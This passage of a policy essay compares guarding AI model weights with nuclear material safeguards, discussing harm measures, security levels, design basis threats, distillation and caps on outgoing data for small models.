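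The lack of a measure of harm is harder to remedy. Engineers can estimate how much radiation an attack on a nuclear plant would release and what dose a person nearby would receive, so a regulator can compare plants and decide which equipment matters. There is no such unit for a stolen model, because the harm depends on how it is used. A thief might use the same weights to write advertising or to design a weapon.

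The best available substitute is testing what a model can help people do, which some company policies already rely on. But the harm also depends on who steals the model and what else they have, so two experts who agreed about the test results could still disagree about whether the model needed SL3 or SL5.

This matters less for deciding whether a developer has failed. Reactor operators' present duty is to prevent significant damage to the core, which stands in for the harm that might follow, so inspectors don't need a dose measurement to find that an operator has failed. For AI, the loss of a usable copy of the weights could stand in for later harm in the same way. That would give inspectors a clear test for failure, though choosing which models to protect would still require judgment.

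### Which differences defeat the method?

Where guarding weights differs from guarding nuclear material, the method can be adapted if a developer could still prevent the theft by meeting a revised duty. The method fails if the harm could happen even when the developer had done everything the duty required.

By that test, most of the differences call for changes. The regulator can count copies instead of sites, account for outgoing data instead of weighing the asset, and set how long a theft takes by limiting how fast data can leave. It can end the strictest protection when freely available models match a closed model's dangerous abilities. Registration or control of data centers can stand in for a license. Because nobody can recall a stolen copy, nearly all the protection has to come before the theft is complete, which is a reason to set a higher standard than for uranium.

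Guarding weights against a design basis threat does not keep a model's abilities from competitors who use distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. A developer could stop every attacker in the threat description and still lose much of its lead to competitors who collect those outputs through customer accounts. The release of an equally capable open model, which the developer cannot control, has a similar effect.

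Small models could become another such case. Ten billion parameters stored at four bits each take up only five gigabytes. A limit of 5 percent a year would allow everyone who worked with the model to take out a total of 250 megabytes, a quarter of what RAND would let a single researcher take out in a month. RAND warns that capping outgoing data may stop being practical if models of that size become dangerous. A developer would then have to keep the model on an isolated network and give up serving customers with it, or rely on hardware that never reveals the weights.
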